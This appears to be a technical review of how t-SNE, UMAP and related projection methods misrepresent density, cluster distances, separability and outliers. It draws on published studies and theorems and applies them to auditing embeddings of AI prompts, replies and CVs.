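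den-SNE calculates the local radius of every point in the original space, and then does the same for the dots in the plot as they move. It adds a term to the t-SNE loss that rewards agreement between the two sets of radii. Ordinary t-SNE would give the two example points similar radii in the plot. With the extra term, the loss is lower if the dots in the loose group sit farther apart, so gradient descent spreads them out. The original part of the loss still keeps neighbours together.

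Narayan and colleagues tested the methods by comparing density in the plot with local radius in the original space. They used R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, which runs from 0 to 1. They measured density in the plot both by local radius, which favours the new methods because they optimise it directly, and by the number of dots within a fixed distance of each dot, which is closer to what a reader sees.

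| Dataset and measure of density | t-SNE | den-SNE | UMAP | densMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, local radius | 0.004 | 0.650 | 0.045 | 0.590 |
| Lung cancer, number of nearby dots | 0.023 | 0.657 | 0.008 | 0.632 |
| Blood, local radius | 0.052 | 0.704 | 0.000 | 0.712 |
| Blood, number of nearby dots | 0.037 | 0.696 | 0.000 | 0.727 |

The ordinary plots contained practically no information about density, and changing the settings didn't help. On the lung cancer data, R² stayed below 0.05 for every version of t-SNE and UMAP that Narayan and colleagues tried.

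The new methods did far better, but an R² of 0.65 still leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. That is probably accurate enough to show that one group is much more spread out than another, but too rough to compare groups of similar spread. Narayan and colleagues also tried their methods on roundworm cells, human genotypes and images of handwritten digits, but not on text. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) presents software for finding the distorted parts of a plot. It also found less distortion with densMAP than with UMAP on 86,024 roundworm cells.

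Narayan and colleagues checked a pattern from their density-preserving plot against other data. Their densMAP plot of 68,551 blood cells showed one type of monocyte, a type of white blood cell, as a sparse cluster and a second type as a dense one. They then calculated local radii in the original space for two other sets of cells, and the first type had significantly larger radii in both. An auditor could do the same with a chatbot's replies. Calculating the radii doesn't require a plot, so den-SNE is most useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know which groups to compare.

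The evidence conflicts on whether older methods such as PCA and MDS show density well. Jeon and colleagues recommend them for judging density, partly because people in a user study judged it better with such methods. But Narayan and colleagues found that neither preserved density effectively in the lung cancer data. PCA may have failed because it shows spread only along the two plotted directions, so a group spread out mainly in other directions looks compact.

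### Why distances between clusters get lost

Distances between clusters disappear for a different reason, which is that the Gaussian falls off extremely fast. Suppose sigma is about the width of a cluster. A text one width away gets a weight of exp(−1²/2) ≈ 0.61. Texts in other clusters get much less:

- 10 widths away: exp(−10²/2) = exp(−50) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²
- 20 widths away: exp(−20²/2) = exp(−200) ≈ 10⁻⁸⁷

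The ratio between these two weights is enormous, but the loss multiplies each pair's term by its affinity, and both affinities are practically zero. Even a million pairs at 10 widths would contribute less than a trillionth to the loss. Fast versions of t-SNE calculate affinities only for near neighbours and treat the rest as exactly zero, so they don't distinguish 10 widths from 20.

The repulsion between dots still pushes the clusters apart, but its strength depends on where the dots are in the plot, not on the original distances. For example, suppose three clusters, A, B and C, have the same number of texts and the same shape, and in the original space B is 10 cluster widths from A and C is 20. Swapping B and C in a finished plot doesn't change the distances within each cluster, so the attraction stays the same. The full set of distances between dots is also the same, so the repulsion doesn't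 change either. The loss is therefore practically identical, and by t-SNE's measure a plot with C right beside A and B far away is just as good as the reverse.

The starting positions of the dots largely determine which of these plots t-SNE produces. Starting from a PCA layout, as Kobak and Linderman advise, therefore helps, since it can preserve some of the data's real arrangement.

Distances between clusters do affect the result if the perplexity is large enough compared with the clusters. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows this with three Gaussian clusters of 50 points, where one pair is five times as far apart as another:

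| Perplexity | 50 points per cluster | 200 points per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Clusters look equally far apart | No good result |
| 50 | Distances look about right | No good result |
| 100 | Distances look right, but one cluster is far too small | No good result |

A perplexity of 50 worked for the smaller clusters because each point has only 49 others in its own cluster, so it can't have an effective number of 50 neighbours without giving some weight to points in other clusters. Sigma has to grow until those points get appreciable affinities, which depend on how far away they are. In a cluster of 200, a point can have an effective number of 100 neighbours within its own cluster. Raising the perplexity to 200 makes the plot reflect the distances between clusters again.

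This remedy is hard to apply to real data, where clusters have different sizes. A map of 20,000 prompts might contain one cluster of 6,000 and another of 60. At a perplexity of 60, points in the small cluster would have neighbors outside it, but points in the large cluster would not. At the default of 30, points in both clusters would have neighbors only within their own cluster. Wattenberg and colleagues conclude that distances between well-separated clusters in a t-SNE plot "may mean nothing".

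Adjacent clusters are especially easy to over-interpret in a bias audit. Suppose prompts about migrants lie next to prompts about crime in a plot with 30 topics. In a crowded plot, every cluster away from the edge has several neighbors, so some topic had to be next to migrants whatever the model had learned. If that topic had been cooking, the auditors would not have reported it.

den-SNE and densMAP don't directly solve this problem, since the local radius covers only near neighbours. (Jeon and colleagues do show a two-dimensional example in which densMAP kept the distances between points better than UMAP.)

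### Measuring what six methods preserve

De Bodt and colleagues measured these losses on four real datasets. For distances, they calculated the correlation between distances in the original space and those in the plot, where 1 would be a perfect match. For neighbours, they measured what share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space were still among its ten nearest in the plot.

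The table shows results for 23,822 mouse brain cells and the Wikipedia paragraphs. PHATE is a method for data that change gradually, such as measurements of developing cells.

| Method | Brain cells: distances | Brain cells: neighbours | Wikipedia: distances | Wikipedia: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| MDS | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
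| PHATE | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| t-SNE | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| UMAP | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

t-SNE preserved neighbours best in all four datasets, and either PCA or MDS preserved distances best. The brain cells show what this means in practice. The t-SNE and UMAP plots contained about a dozen well-separated families of cells, but gave no indication that these families belong to three major classes. PCA and MDS clearly showed the classes. With a t-SNE plot of harmful replies, an auditor might correctly identify a dozen types of harm and still have no idea which types are related.

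The t-SNE results for Wikipedia are worse. A correlation of 0.27 means the original distances account for only about 7% of the variation in the plotted ones, even though this run started from a PCA layout. This figure covers all pairs of paragraphs, including pairs within the same cluster, so it isn't a direct test of the distances between clusters. But de Bodt and colleagues warn specifically against interpreting those distances. They advise authors to tell readers that the placement of clusters may not be meaningful, and to remove tick marks from the axes because they suggest readers can measure distances in the plot.

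Even neighbours are only modestly preserved. On average, fewer than three of a paragraph's ten nearest neighbours in the t-SNE plot are also among its ten nearest in the original space, and in the UMAP plot fewer than one is. The others may well be paragraphs on the same topic, which would explain why the clusters still make sense. But an auditor who finds two prompts side by side shouldn't assume that the model represents them as near-duplicates.

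### Would PCA or MDS be better for text?

The usual advice for comparing distances is to switch to PCA or MDS. This is good advice for the brain-cell data, where the first two PCA directions held 49% of the variance (after an initial reduction to 50 dimensions) and the correlation for distances was 0.92.

For the Wikipedia paragraphs, where the first two directions held only 6.6% of the variance, PCA's correlation was 0.32, barely higher than t-SNE's 0.27. An auditor who switched from t-SNE to PCA would lose the visible topics for almost no gain in correlation.

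MDS is a stronger alternative because it shows distances somewhat more accurately, with a correlation of 0.63, which corresponds to about 40% of the variation. But its plot was a blur with no visible clusters to compare, and its score for neighbours rounds to zero. The auditor could colour the dots by group and compare the groups' centres, but many groups would probably overlap.

The share of variance isn't a reliable test of whether PCA will work, either. De Bodt and colleagues also plotted the genotypes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. The first two PCA directions held only 5.8% of the variance, less than for Wikipedia, yet the correlation for distances was 0.83. This is probably because the rest of the variation adds a similar amount to every distance, so the differences between distances come mostly from broad ancestry, which PCA shows. An auditor should therefore calculate the correlation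 for the embeddings being audited.

The results also depend on the measure. De Bodt and colleagues also divided each distance in the plot by the original distance, scaled these ratios to average 1, and calculated how much they varied. Lower scores are better. By this measure, t-SNE beat PCA in all four datasets. On Wikipedia, t-SNE scored 0.22 and PCA scored 0.28, while MDS did best with 0.19.

This score supports t-SNE less than it first appears to, because dots scattered at random over a disc would also score about 0.22 if all the original distances were equal. The distances between the Wikipedia paragraphs are all fairly similar, so a plot can get a good score without showing which paragraphs are farther apart. De Bodt and colleagues also caution that the absolute values of such measures are hard to interpret.

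A variant called multiscale t-SNE combines the local detail of t-SNE with a large-scale layout similar to that of MDS. It could help with data like the brain cells, but it looks less promising for text if the MDS layout shows no clear structure.

If an auditor only needs to know how far apart some labelled groups are, a table may work better than a plot. For each pair of groups, the auditor can average the distances between their texts in the original embedding space. Ten groups give 45 averages, which fit in a small table and aren't distorted by projection.

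### How often researchers misread the plots

Jeon and colleagues reviewed how visualisation specialists use these methods. They searched the field's main journals and conferences for visual analytics papers published since 2008, when t-SNE appeared, and narrowed 312 results to 136. Two coders independently recorded each paper's methods, tasks and reasons for choosing the methods. Their agreement was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, before they settled their disagreements through discussion. Jeon and colleagues counted a paper as misusing a method if earlier research had found the method unsuitable for the task.

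Most papers used suitable methods for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. Suitable methods were much less common for tasks that involve distance, density or the separation of labelled groups. t-SNE, the most common method, accounted for the most misuse. UMAP appeared in only 31 papers but had the highest rate of misuse. Authors often justified using t-SNE and UMAP, even for unsuitable tasks, by saying that these methods represent the data faithfully.

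Warnings don't seem to have changed this. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* came out in 2016, and a similar guide to UMAP came out in 2019. Jeon and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the papers from 2016 onward, and again with only those from 2019 onward, and found much the same pattern.

These counts are a rough measure of the problem. Jeon and colleagues counted mismatches between methods and tasks, but didn't check whether the papers' conclusions were wrong. They judged suitability mainly by the name of the method, because almost none of the papers reported their settings. By that rule, a PCA plot of the Wikipedia paragraphs would count as suitable for comparing clusters, although it was hardly better than t-SNE. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendation is a heuristic with exceptions. They also found misuse beyond t-SNE and UMAP, in around half of the papers that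 used PCA or MDS.

To find out why misuse is so common, they interviewed 12 people who regularly use such plots, half of them visual analytics researchers and half from other fields. Some of the answers were surprisingly frank:

- Eight had tuned settings by hand to get a picture that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated groups. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did.
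- Five had used t-SNE or UMAP because colleagues recommended it. One had followed an advisor's suggestion "without verification".
- Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.
- Three chose UMAP because they thought a less familiar method might draw criticism from reviewers.
- Two had asked ChatGPT which method to use.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that people lack both the knowledge to use these methods properly and the motivation to acquire it. They then asked eight experts why earlier warnings had failed. Five pointed to the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes alternatives harder to find and run. Two suggested that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters. The study included only 20 interviews, so these counts are weak evidence, but the same incentives would apply to audit teams. A team under time pressure will probably use the method its readers recognise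 and keep the plot that looks clearest.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common way of reading a plot was to compare several clusters, which 46 of the papers did, but the review doesn't count how many of them misread the distances. PCA was by far the most popular method in these fields. Distances are more defensible to compare in a PCA plot than in a t-SNE plot, so comparing them would probably do more harm in audits that rely on t-SNE.

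The papers in this sample rarely compared the density of clusters, but the review criticises one that compared their size. The researchers used a neural network to reduce images of mouse brain activity to two dimensions. For each experimental condition, they calculated the average distance of the points from their centre in the two-dimensional picture, and drew conclusions from the differences. The network may have distorted those distances, so the comparison may be misleading. An auditor who calculated the radius of each cluster in a t-SNE plot would have the same problem. The numbers would look more rigorous than a judgment by eye, but they would measure the same distorted sizes.

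## Does a visible gap prove that two groups are separate?

A visible gap in a t-SNE plot doesn't prove that two groups are far apart in the original space. t-SNE can produce exactly the same gap when texts are three times as far from the other group as from their own and when they are only 4% farther. But if the gap also divides the points by colour, it is usually good evidence that a classifier could tell the groups apart, which is all that many audit claims need. A missing gap is weaker evidence that a classifier couldn't, because t-SNE can mix groups that are easy to separate in the original space.

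### When clusters are sure to appear

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE shows clusters if the data contain clear enough ones. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies the affinities. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Any two texts in the same cluster have at least a tenth of the affinity they would have if every text shared its weight equally among its own cluster.
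- The exaggeration factor and the step size suit the data. The usual values do, up to roughly 20,000 points.
- The dots start very close to the centre of the plot.

Each cluster then contracts exponentially fast into a small ball, which is smaller when the cluster's texts have less affinity with other clusters. Two clusters could still contract onto the same spot, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely when the dots start at random positions.

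In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) prove that t-SNE is very likely to make clusters visible under certain conditions. They call a cluster visible if the distance between any two of its dots is at most half the distance from either dot to any dot outside the cluster. The theorem requires distances between embeddings to be similar within each cluster and somewhat larger between clusters. Each cluster must be at least a tenth of the average size, and the number of clusters must be far below the fifth root of the number of texts, which is about 6 for 10,000 texts. Under these conditions, early exaggeration makes every cluster visible with a probability of at least 99%.

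The theorem's settings are far from normal practice. With 10,000 texts in two clusters, it requires an exaggeration factor well above 3,700 and well below 10,000, whereas the usual factor is 12. The theorem also describes the layout at the end of early exaggeration, before most of the run has happened. In experiments for *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026), Li and Mossel found that the finished plot differed significantly from that layout.

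Real data rarely meet the conditions either. In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked seven clustered datasets against the conditions of Arora and colleagues, and none met them. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within clusters had lower affinity than Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem requires. t-SNE is known for separating handwritten digits well, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They are also of little use to an auditor, who can't check them without already knowing the clusters.

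A more basic limitation is that these theorems assume the data are clustered and describe the plot that results. An auditor needs to infer something about the data from the plot, and the theorems don't justify that inference. Linderman and Steinerberger do argue that a plot made with a large exaggeration factor can't show more clusters than the data contain, but they too assume that the data are clustered.

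### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Adding the same constant C to every *squared* distance leaves t-SNE's affinities unchanged, just as multiplying every distance by the same factor does. The weight of a text at squared distance d² becomes

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor is the same for all the other texts, so it cancels when t-SNE divides each weight by the sum of the weights. The affinities and the perplexity at this sigma are therefore the same as before, so the search finds the same sigma.

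Suppose that all squared distances are 1 within two groups and 9 between them, and that we add 100 to each:

| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between groups | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a group | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between groups | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Weight of a text in the same group relative to one in the other group (sigma = 1) | 55 | 55 |

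The silhouette score falls from reasonable to far below weak by the usual rule of thumb. Yet the affinities t-SNE uses are unchanged, so it would produce the same plot from the same starting positions.

Data like this is easy to construct by giving each text an extra coordinate of its own, with the value √50 for that text and 0 for all the others. Any two texts then differ in two of the extra coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Each extra coordinate acts as a large feature that only one text has and that is unrelated to its group.

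### What the theorems rule out

Bergam and colleagues used this property to derive several results about what a reader can't infer from a t-SNE plot. If you add a very large constant to all the squared distances and then scale them down, the points end up almost equally far apart. Verma's slides, *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, give an example with three points. If we read the numbers as squared distances, they start at 5, 10 and 10. Adding 10,000 to each and dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0005, 1.0010 and 1.0010.

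Their Theorem 3 applies to nearly any dataset divided into groups. For any fraction, say a hundredth, there is another dataset with the same number of points whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original score. The two datasets have the same possible final t-SNE layouts at every perplexity. For two groups of equal size, Corollary 4 gives a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 that is the best possible t-SNE plot for datasets with scores anywhere between 0 and 1.

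Theorem 5 concerns the opposite problem, in which nearly identical data produce different plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets that could have produced them and whose squared distances differ by less than any chosen percentage, such as 1%.

Bergam and colleagues also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They calculated the squared distances between all the cells, scaled them down, added 1 to each, and used MDS to find points with the resulting squared distances. The two t-SNE plots were nearly indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor data were far weaker. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets, but put them in different places. The match is no longer exact when analysts first reduce the data with PCA, as many do, but in a test on 1,000 artificial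 points, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots.

In one demonstration of the instability, 200 points were placed equally far apart, and their squared distances were then changed by at most 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different plots in both t-SNE and UMAP. Such small differences matter because t-SNE adjusts sigma, which controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance, to suit them. If a text has neighbours at squared distances of 1.00 and 1.01, a sigma of 0.045 gives the nearer one about 12 times the weight of the other.

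If the distances were exactly equal, all the affinities would be equal. A flat plot can't show more than three separate dots equally far apart, so the loss is lowest when every dot is in the same place, as Li and Mossel prove. Any structure that t-SNE shows in nearly equidistant data therefore comes from small deviations from equal distance, which could be a faint real pattern or an accident of the sample.

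An exact impostor may not fit in a model's embedding space. For n points, the proof may use up to n − 1 dimensions, so an impostor for 5,000 prompts could need 4,999, more than the 4,096 in a LLaMA-3.1-8B hidden state. But high-dimensional noise has nearly the same effect, because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension rose, but the plots hardly changed.

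The theorem of Arora and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. For Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, it requires the centres to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. In 4,096 dimensions that distance is 8, while each cloud has a radius of about 64. Squared distances then average 8,192 within a cloud and 8,256 between clouds, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.004. Real clusters that are barely separated by this measure can therefore be clearly visible in the plot.

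### Far apart, or easy to tell apart?

In slides about the paper, Bergam and colleagues say that a clustered plot doesn't mean that the data are clustered. This is right if "clustered" means having a high silhouette score. But in the worked example, every text is still closer to its own group (10.05) than to the other group (10.44). A classifier that gives each text the label of its nearest neighbour would make no mistakes. Adding a constant never changes the order of the distances, and Bergam and colleagues stress that their impostor keeps every cell's neighbours in the same order. So the theorem shows that a plot may not reveal how strongly two groups are separated, but it doesn't show that t-SNE created the groups.

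"Separate" can mean two things. Groups are separated by distance if texts are much closer to their own group than to the other, which the silhouette score measures. Groups are separable if some rule can assign texts to the right group with few errors, including texts not used to find the rule. Two groups can be perfectly separable and still have a silhouette score near zero.

The relevant sense of "separate" depends on the claim. The claim that a model's hidden states distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones requires only separability, since a safety filter could act on a small but consistent difference. The claim that an encoder represents men's and women's CVs as very different is about distance. In the shifted example, two texts from different groups have a squared distance of 109, compared with 101 for two texts from the same group. An auditor would be wrong to call these groups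 very different, and the plot would not reveal the error.

However, a low silhouette score isn't reassuring by itself. Suppose the two groups are men's and women's CVs, and a recruiter uses a search tool to find the ten CVs most similar to that of a successful male employee. With the distances in the shifted example, all ten would be from men. CVs from different groups are only 4% farther apart than CVs from the same group, but the tool uses only the order of the distances. For this use, the auditor needs to examine the nearest neighbours rather than the size of the gap.

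A gap is much stronger evidence that two groups differ if the dots are coloured by group and the two colours fall on opposite sides. t-SNE doesn't use the labels when it places the dots, so it has no built-in tendency to separate them by label. Suppose a plot of 20 texts, ten from each group, has two islands of ten dots. If position had nothing to do with group, the chance that the islands matched the groups exactly would be 2 in 184,756, or about 1 in 92,000. With hundreds of dots, an exact match would be far too unlikely to be a coincidence, even if the auditor picked the best of 100 plots.

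Such a match shows that something associated with the label affects the distances, but it doesn't identify what. If the harmful prompts came from one website and the harmless ones from another, the cause could be a difference in formatting. New prompts from a third website might not separate.

A classifier can overfit the labels, which t-SNE can't do because it doesn't use them. With 600 prompts and 4,096 numbers per prompt, a flat boundary can nearly always perfectly separate the prompts by any set of labels, even random ones. Perfect accuracy on the prompts used to fit the boundary therefore doesn't prove that the groups are separate, so the auditor has to test the boundary on new prompts.

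Gaps between dots of the same colour are much weaker evidence. t-SNE can draw clumps in pure random noise at low perplexity, and a mathematical result suggests that the problem isn't limited to that setting. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) studies data that look the same from every direction, such as a single round cloud. It shows that t-SNE's loss has infinitely many distinct layouts where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent would not move the dots. Some of these layouts contain clusters that aren't in the data. For ordinary flat plots, the result depends on two unproved conjectures, and some of the layouts may be so unstable that a real run would never stop there.

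An auditor might confirm unlabelled islands by running a clustering algorithm on the embeddings. This is sensible, but spectral clustering, which groups points by the links between neighbours, would be a poor choice. Cai and Ma (2022), in *Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data*, showed that t-SNE's early exaggeration is asymptotically equivalent to a standard computation in spectral methods. Linderman and Steinerberger had already warned against using t-SNE and spectral clustering to verify each other.

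### Why the same property can be useful

Ignoring an added constant may be one of t-SNE's strengths. Lee and Verleysen (2011) argue in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants* that this property helps explain why t-SNE and related methods outperform older methods that try to match distances directly.

Their argument starts from how distances behave in many dimensions. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the squared distances, divided by their mean, is √(2/d). In two dimensions this ratio is 1, so some pairs are much closer together than others. In 768 dimensions it is about 0.05, so nearly all pairs are similarly far apart. Subtracting a large constant from the squared distances would increase their relative variation, making them more like distances in a plot. t-SNE has the same effect without anyone having to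 choose the constant.

This reply is convincing for claims about separability. If the extra 100 in the worked example is noise, a method that ignores it recovers the two groups, but a method that tries to preserve the distances is likely to blur them. The reply doesn't help with claims about distance. An auditor may care about the information that t-SNE discards, such as how much two CVs differ for reasons unrelated to gender.

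The filtering can also fail if the data contain near-copies, because noise adds almost nothing to the distance between a text and its near-copy. Suppose each group in the example has 100 texts, one text has a near-copy at a squared distance of almost 0, and we add 100 to all of that text's other squared distances. At a perplexity of 30, the near-copy now gets about half of the text's weight, and any other text in the same group gets only about 1.5 times as much as a text in the other group. Before the addition, practically none of the weight went to the other group. A set of attack prompts written from a few templates could contain many near-copies, which would be worth removing before plotting.

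### Clusters that the plot fails to show

t-SNE can also miss real clusters. Yang and colleagues present five datasets, ranging from 58,000 to 11 million points, in which high affinities are clearly concentrated within known clusters. The t-SNE plots didn't show the clusters in any of them. Three looked like a diamond full of small fragments, one was nearly a single ball, and the largest was what the researchers call a "hairball".

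On the three smallest datasets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, several alternatives to the Student-t curve, and two other algorithms for minimising the loss. None of these changes improved the plots, although the two algorithms usually achieved a lower loss. The researchers' own method, which *Stochastic cluster embedding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes, produced plots that showed the clusters clearly but had a higher t-SNE loss. An auditor who keeps the run with the lowest loss may therefore keep a plot that hides the groups.

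The three researchers all helped develop the rival method, so they have an interest in showing that t-SNE fails. They also used small perplexities for such large datasets, at most 0.26% of the number of points, which may explain the fragments. However, they report that larger perplexities left only one big clump.

When expected groups don't appear, an auditor needs to know whether the data, the perplexity or the layout is responsible. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, developed a way to find out by examining the affinities before t-SNE places any dots. They drop the weakest affinities and treat the remaining pairs as linked. Then they calculate two measures for each text:

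- Precision is the share of its linked weight that goes to texts with the same label.
- Recall is high if the text has links to the others with its label. In a looser version, a chain of links through texts with that label also counts.

If precision is low even with small neighbourhoods, the groups are mixed in the affinities, and no layout of those affinities is likely to separate them. If precision is high but recall is low, each group will probably break into pieces, and a higher perplexity may join the pieces. If both are high and the plot still doesn't show the groups, the layout is the problem.

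They applied this to 19,029 nerve-fibre paths in the brain, each with 40 numbers and one of eight labels. At the default perplexity of 30, t-SNE split each class into several clusters. Using the two measures together, they arrived at a perplexity of 606. One class was still poorly connected and needed about 1,331, but at higher values some of the other classes began to merge, so no single perplexity suited them all. In a UMAP plot of the same data, one class appeared to be split by another running through its middle. Its recall was high, which suggested that the split was an artefact, and a second run with the same settings drew the class in one piece.

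The method is better for diagnosis than for choosing a plot to publish. It uses the labels to find the perplexity that best reveals the labelled groups, so a gap in the resulting plot is unsurprising and doesn't support the auditor's hypothesis. An auditor could report the precision and the perplexity so that readers can judge how mixed the groups are without relying on the plot.

Some failures are not specific to t-SNE. Verma shows that every two-dimensional method must miss clear clusters in some datasets, because a flat plot has limited room. If clusters must be at least a tenth of the plot's width apart to be visible, no method can guarantee to show more than about 100 of them. A few planted points can also hide a gap.

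Even in a small dataset with only two groups, t-SNE can mix groups that are easy to separate. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the means of two groups differ by 4 in one coordinate and are equal in the rest. A classifier that uses only that coordinate would be right about 98% of the time. But the difference adds an average of only 16 to the squared distance between texts from different groups, and squared distances average about 8,200 and typically vary by about 180. A text's nearest neighbours would come from its own group only slightly more than half the time, and t-SNE would probably draw a single mixed cloud. An auditor who saw such a cloud in a plot of men's and women's CVs might report that the model doesn't encode gender, even though a hiring tool built on the same hidden states could infer gender almost perfectly.

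## Can rare failures or planted examples distort the plot or vanish from it?

t-SNE usually puts an outlier, a text far from all the others in the original space, at the edge of a cluster or inside one, so a rare failure can be hard to spot. A few points planted between the clusters can also make the clusters disappear from the plot. This matters because a safety audit often looks for exceptions, such as one reply with working instructions for a weapon among 9,999 harmless ones.

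### Why t-SNE pulls outliers in

t-SNE guarantees every text a total affinity of at least 1/2n in the original space (0.0005 with 1,000 texts), but it sets no minimum in the plot. Bergam and colleagues show that if a dot is at least γ from every other dot, and the others are at most β apart, its total affinity in the plot is at most

1 / (2 + (n − 2)(1 + γ²) / (1 + β²))

Suppose the other dots are up to 50 units apart and the outlier's dot is 500 units away. Its affinity in the plot is then at most about 0.00001, which is a fiftieth of the minimum in the original space. In the spring picture, attraction far exceeds repulsion, so the dot moves back towards the rest.

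An outlier's distance from the other texts hardly affects its position in the plot. Moving it farther away in a direction in which the other texts don't vary adds the same constant to all its squared distances, and this constant cancels out in t-SNE. A text 10 cluster widths away can therefore land in practically the same place as one 10,000 widths away.

Schubert and Gertz (2017), in *Intrinsic t-Stochastic Neighbor Embedding for Visualization and Outlier Detection*, attribute the problem to the step in which t-SNE averages the two affinities between each pair of points. Suppose the affinity from an outlier to its nearest neighbour is 0.2, but the affinity in the other direction is only 0.0002 because the neighbour has other points closer to it. The average is about 0.1, so the link stays strong. Schubert and Gertz instead take the square root of the product, which is about 0.006. They also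 advise against using positions in a t-SNE plot to find outliers.

### How far out can a dot be?

Bergam and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any data. They measure how extreme an outlier is with an outlier number, α. In a plot, α is the width of the widest empty strip separating one dot from all the others, divided by the largest distance between any two of the others (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). For example, if the other dots are up to 40 units apart and the strip is 20 units wide, α is 0.5. In more dimensions, the strip becomes the space between two parallel hyperplanes.

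Their Theorem 9 gives an upper bound on the outlier number of any layout at which gradient descent could stop, for any dataset of more than two points and any permitted perplexity. The bound is 3.266 plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of points grows. For 1,000 points, it is about 3.27.

The theorem proves that a plot can't show how extreme an outlier is beyond a distance of three plot widths from the other dots. A dot that far away would still be easy to see, so the theorem doesn't prove that outliers disappear. The stronger evidence that they do comes from experiments, in which t-SNE plots seldom had an outlier number above 0.2. Sometimes the number was 0, meaning that the outlier's dot lay among the others.

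One experiment used 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, each described by 30 numbers. The t-SNE plot mixed the frauds with the legitimate transactions, while a PCA plot separated most of the frauds from the rest. An auditor who saw only the t-SNE plot would have had little reason to suspect that 1% of the data was unusual.

Every fraud had a positive outlier number relative to the legitimate transactions, but that is weak evidence in 30 dimensions. In a sample of 5,000 points from one round Gaussian cloud, a typical point is about 5.5 units from the centre and the others usually reach no farther than about 4 units in its direction, so most points would count as outliers too. The contrast with PCA is better evidence, because PCA showed a difference in the same data that t-SNE didn't show.

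However, PCA isn't a reliable remedy. Onderwater (2013), in *Outlier Preservation by Dimensionality Reduction Techniques*, tested three methods on sensor readings of light in offices, Wi-Fi signals in a library and noise in a kindergarten. Each dataset had 500 measurements from five to seven sensors. Onderwater looked for outliers on the outer boundary of the original data, did the same in the plot, and scored the overlap between the two lists from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

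| Method | Light | Wi-Fi signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PCA | 0.33 | 0 | 0.35 |
| MDS | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

PCA shows an outlier only if it stands out in one of the directions in which the data vary most. MDS did well because Onderwater used a version that heavily penalises errors in large distances, and an outlier is far from every other point. Repeating t-SNE from other starting positions didn't help, and runs with a lower loss were no better at keeping outliers. The datasets tested were small and had few dimensions, so MDS may do worse on embeddings.

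Other nonlinear methods may also do better than t-SNE. *A geometric framework for outlier detection in high-dimensional data* (2023) reports that manifold learning, a family of mostly nonlinear projection methods, can make outliers visible, and that standard outlier scores work on the projected points. Its experiments mostly use curves, with some images and graphs.

### Did a user study find the opposite?

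Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers, which seems to contradict these results. They cite a user study by Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, as evidence that the two methods are the most effective for this task. But the study's 60 participants didn't have to find outliers. They looked at plots of eight datasets, made with 12 methods, and did four tasks: identify clusters, say which cluster a point belongs to, find the nearest cluster, and find the densest one.

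The second task comes closest. Participants saw one red dot among grey ones and drew a line around the cluster that contained it. To make this hard, Xia and colleagues chose as the red dot the point with the lowest silhouette score in the original space, which usually lies near the boundary between clusters. On average, about 86% of the dots that participants selected in UMAP plots belonged to the right cluster, compared with 85% in t-SNE plots and 67% across all 12 methods.

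The red dot always belonged to a cluster, so the study tested only borderline members. A method that moved every outlier into the nearest cluster could still do very well on it. Jeon and colleagues probably cite the study because their outlier task includes deciding whether a point is a cluster member or an outlier. The two results are compatible. The study suggests that a t-SNE plot can help an auditor classify a prompt that might belong to either of two categories, but it gives no reason to trust the plot to reveal a reply unlike any other.

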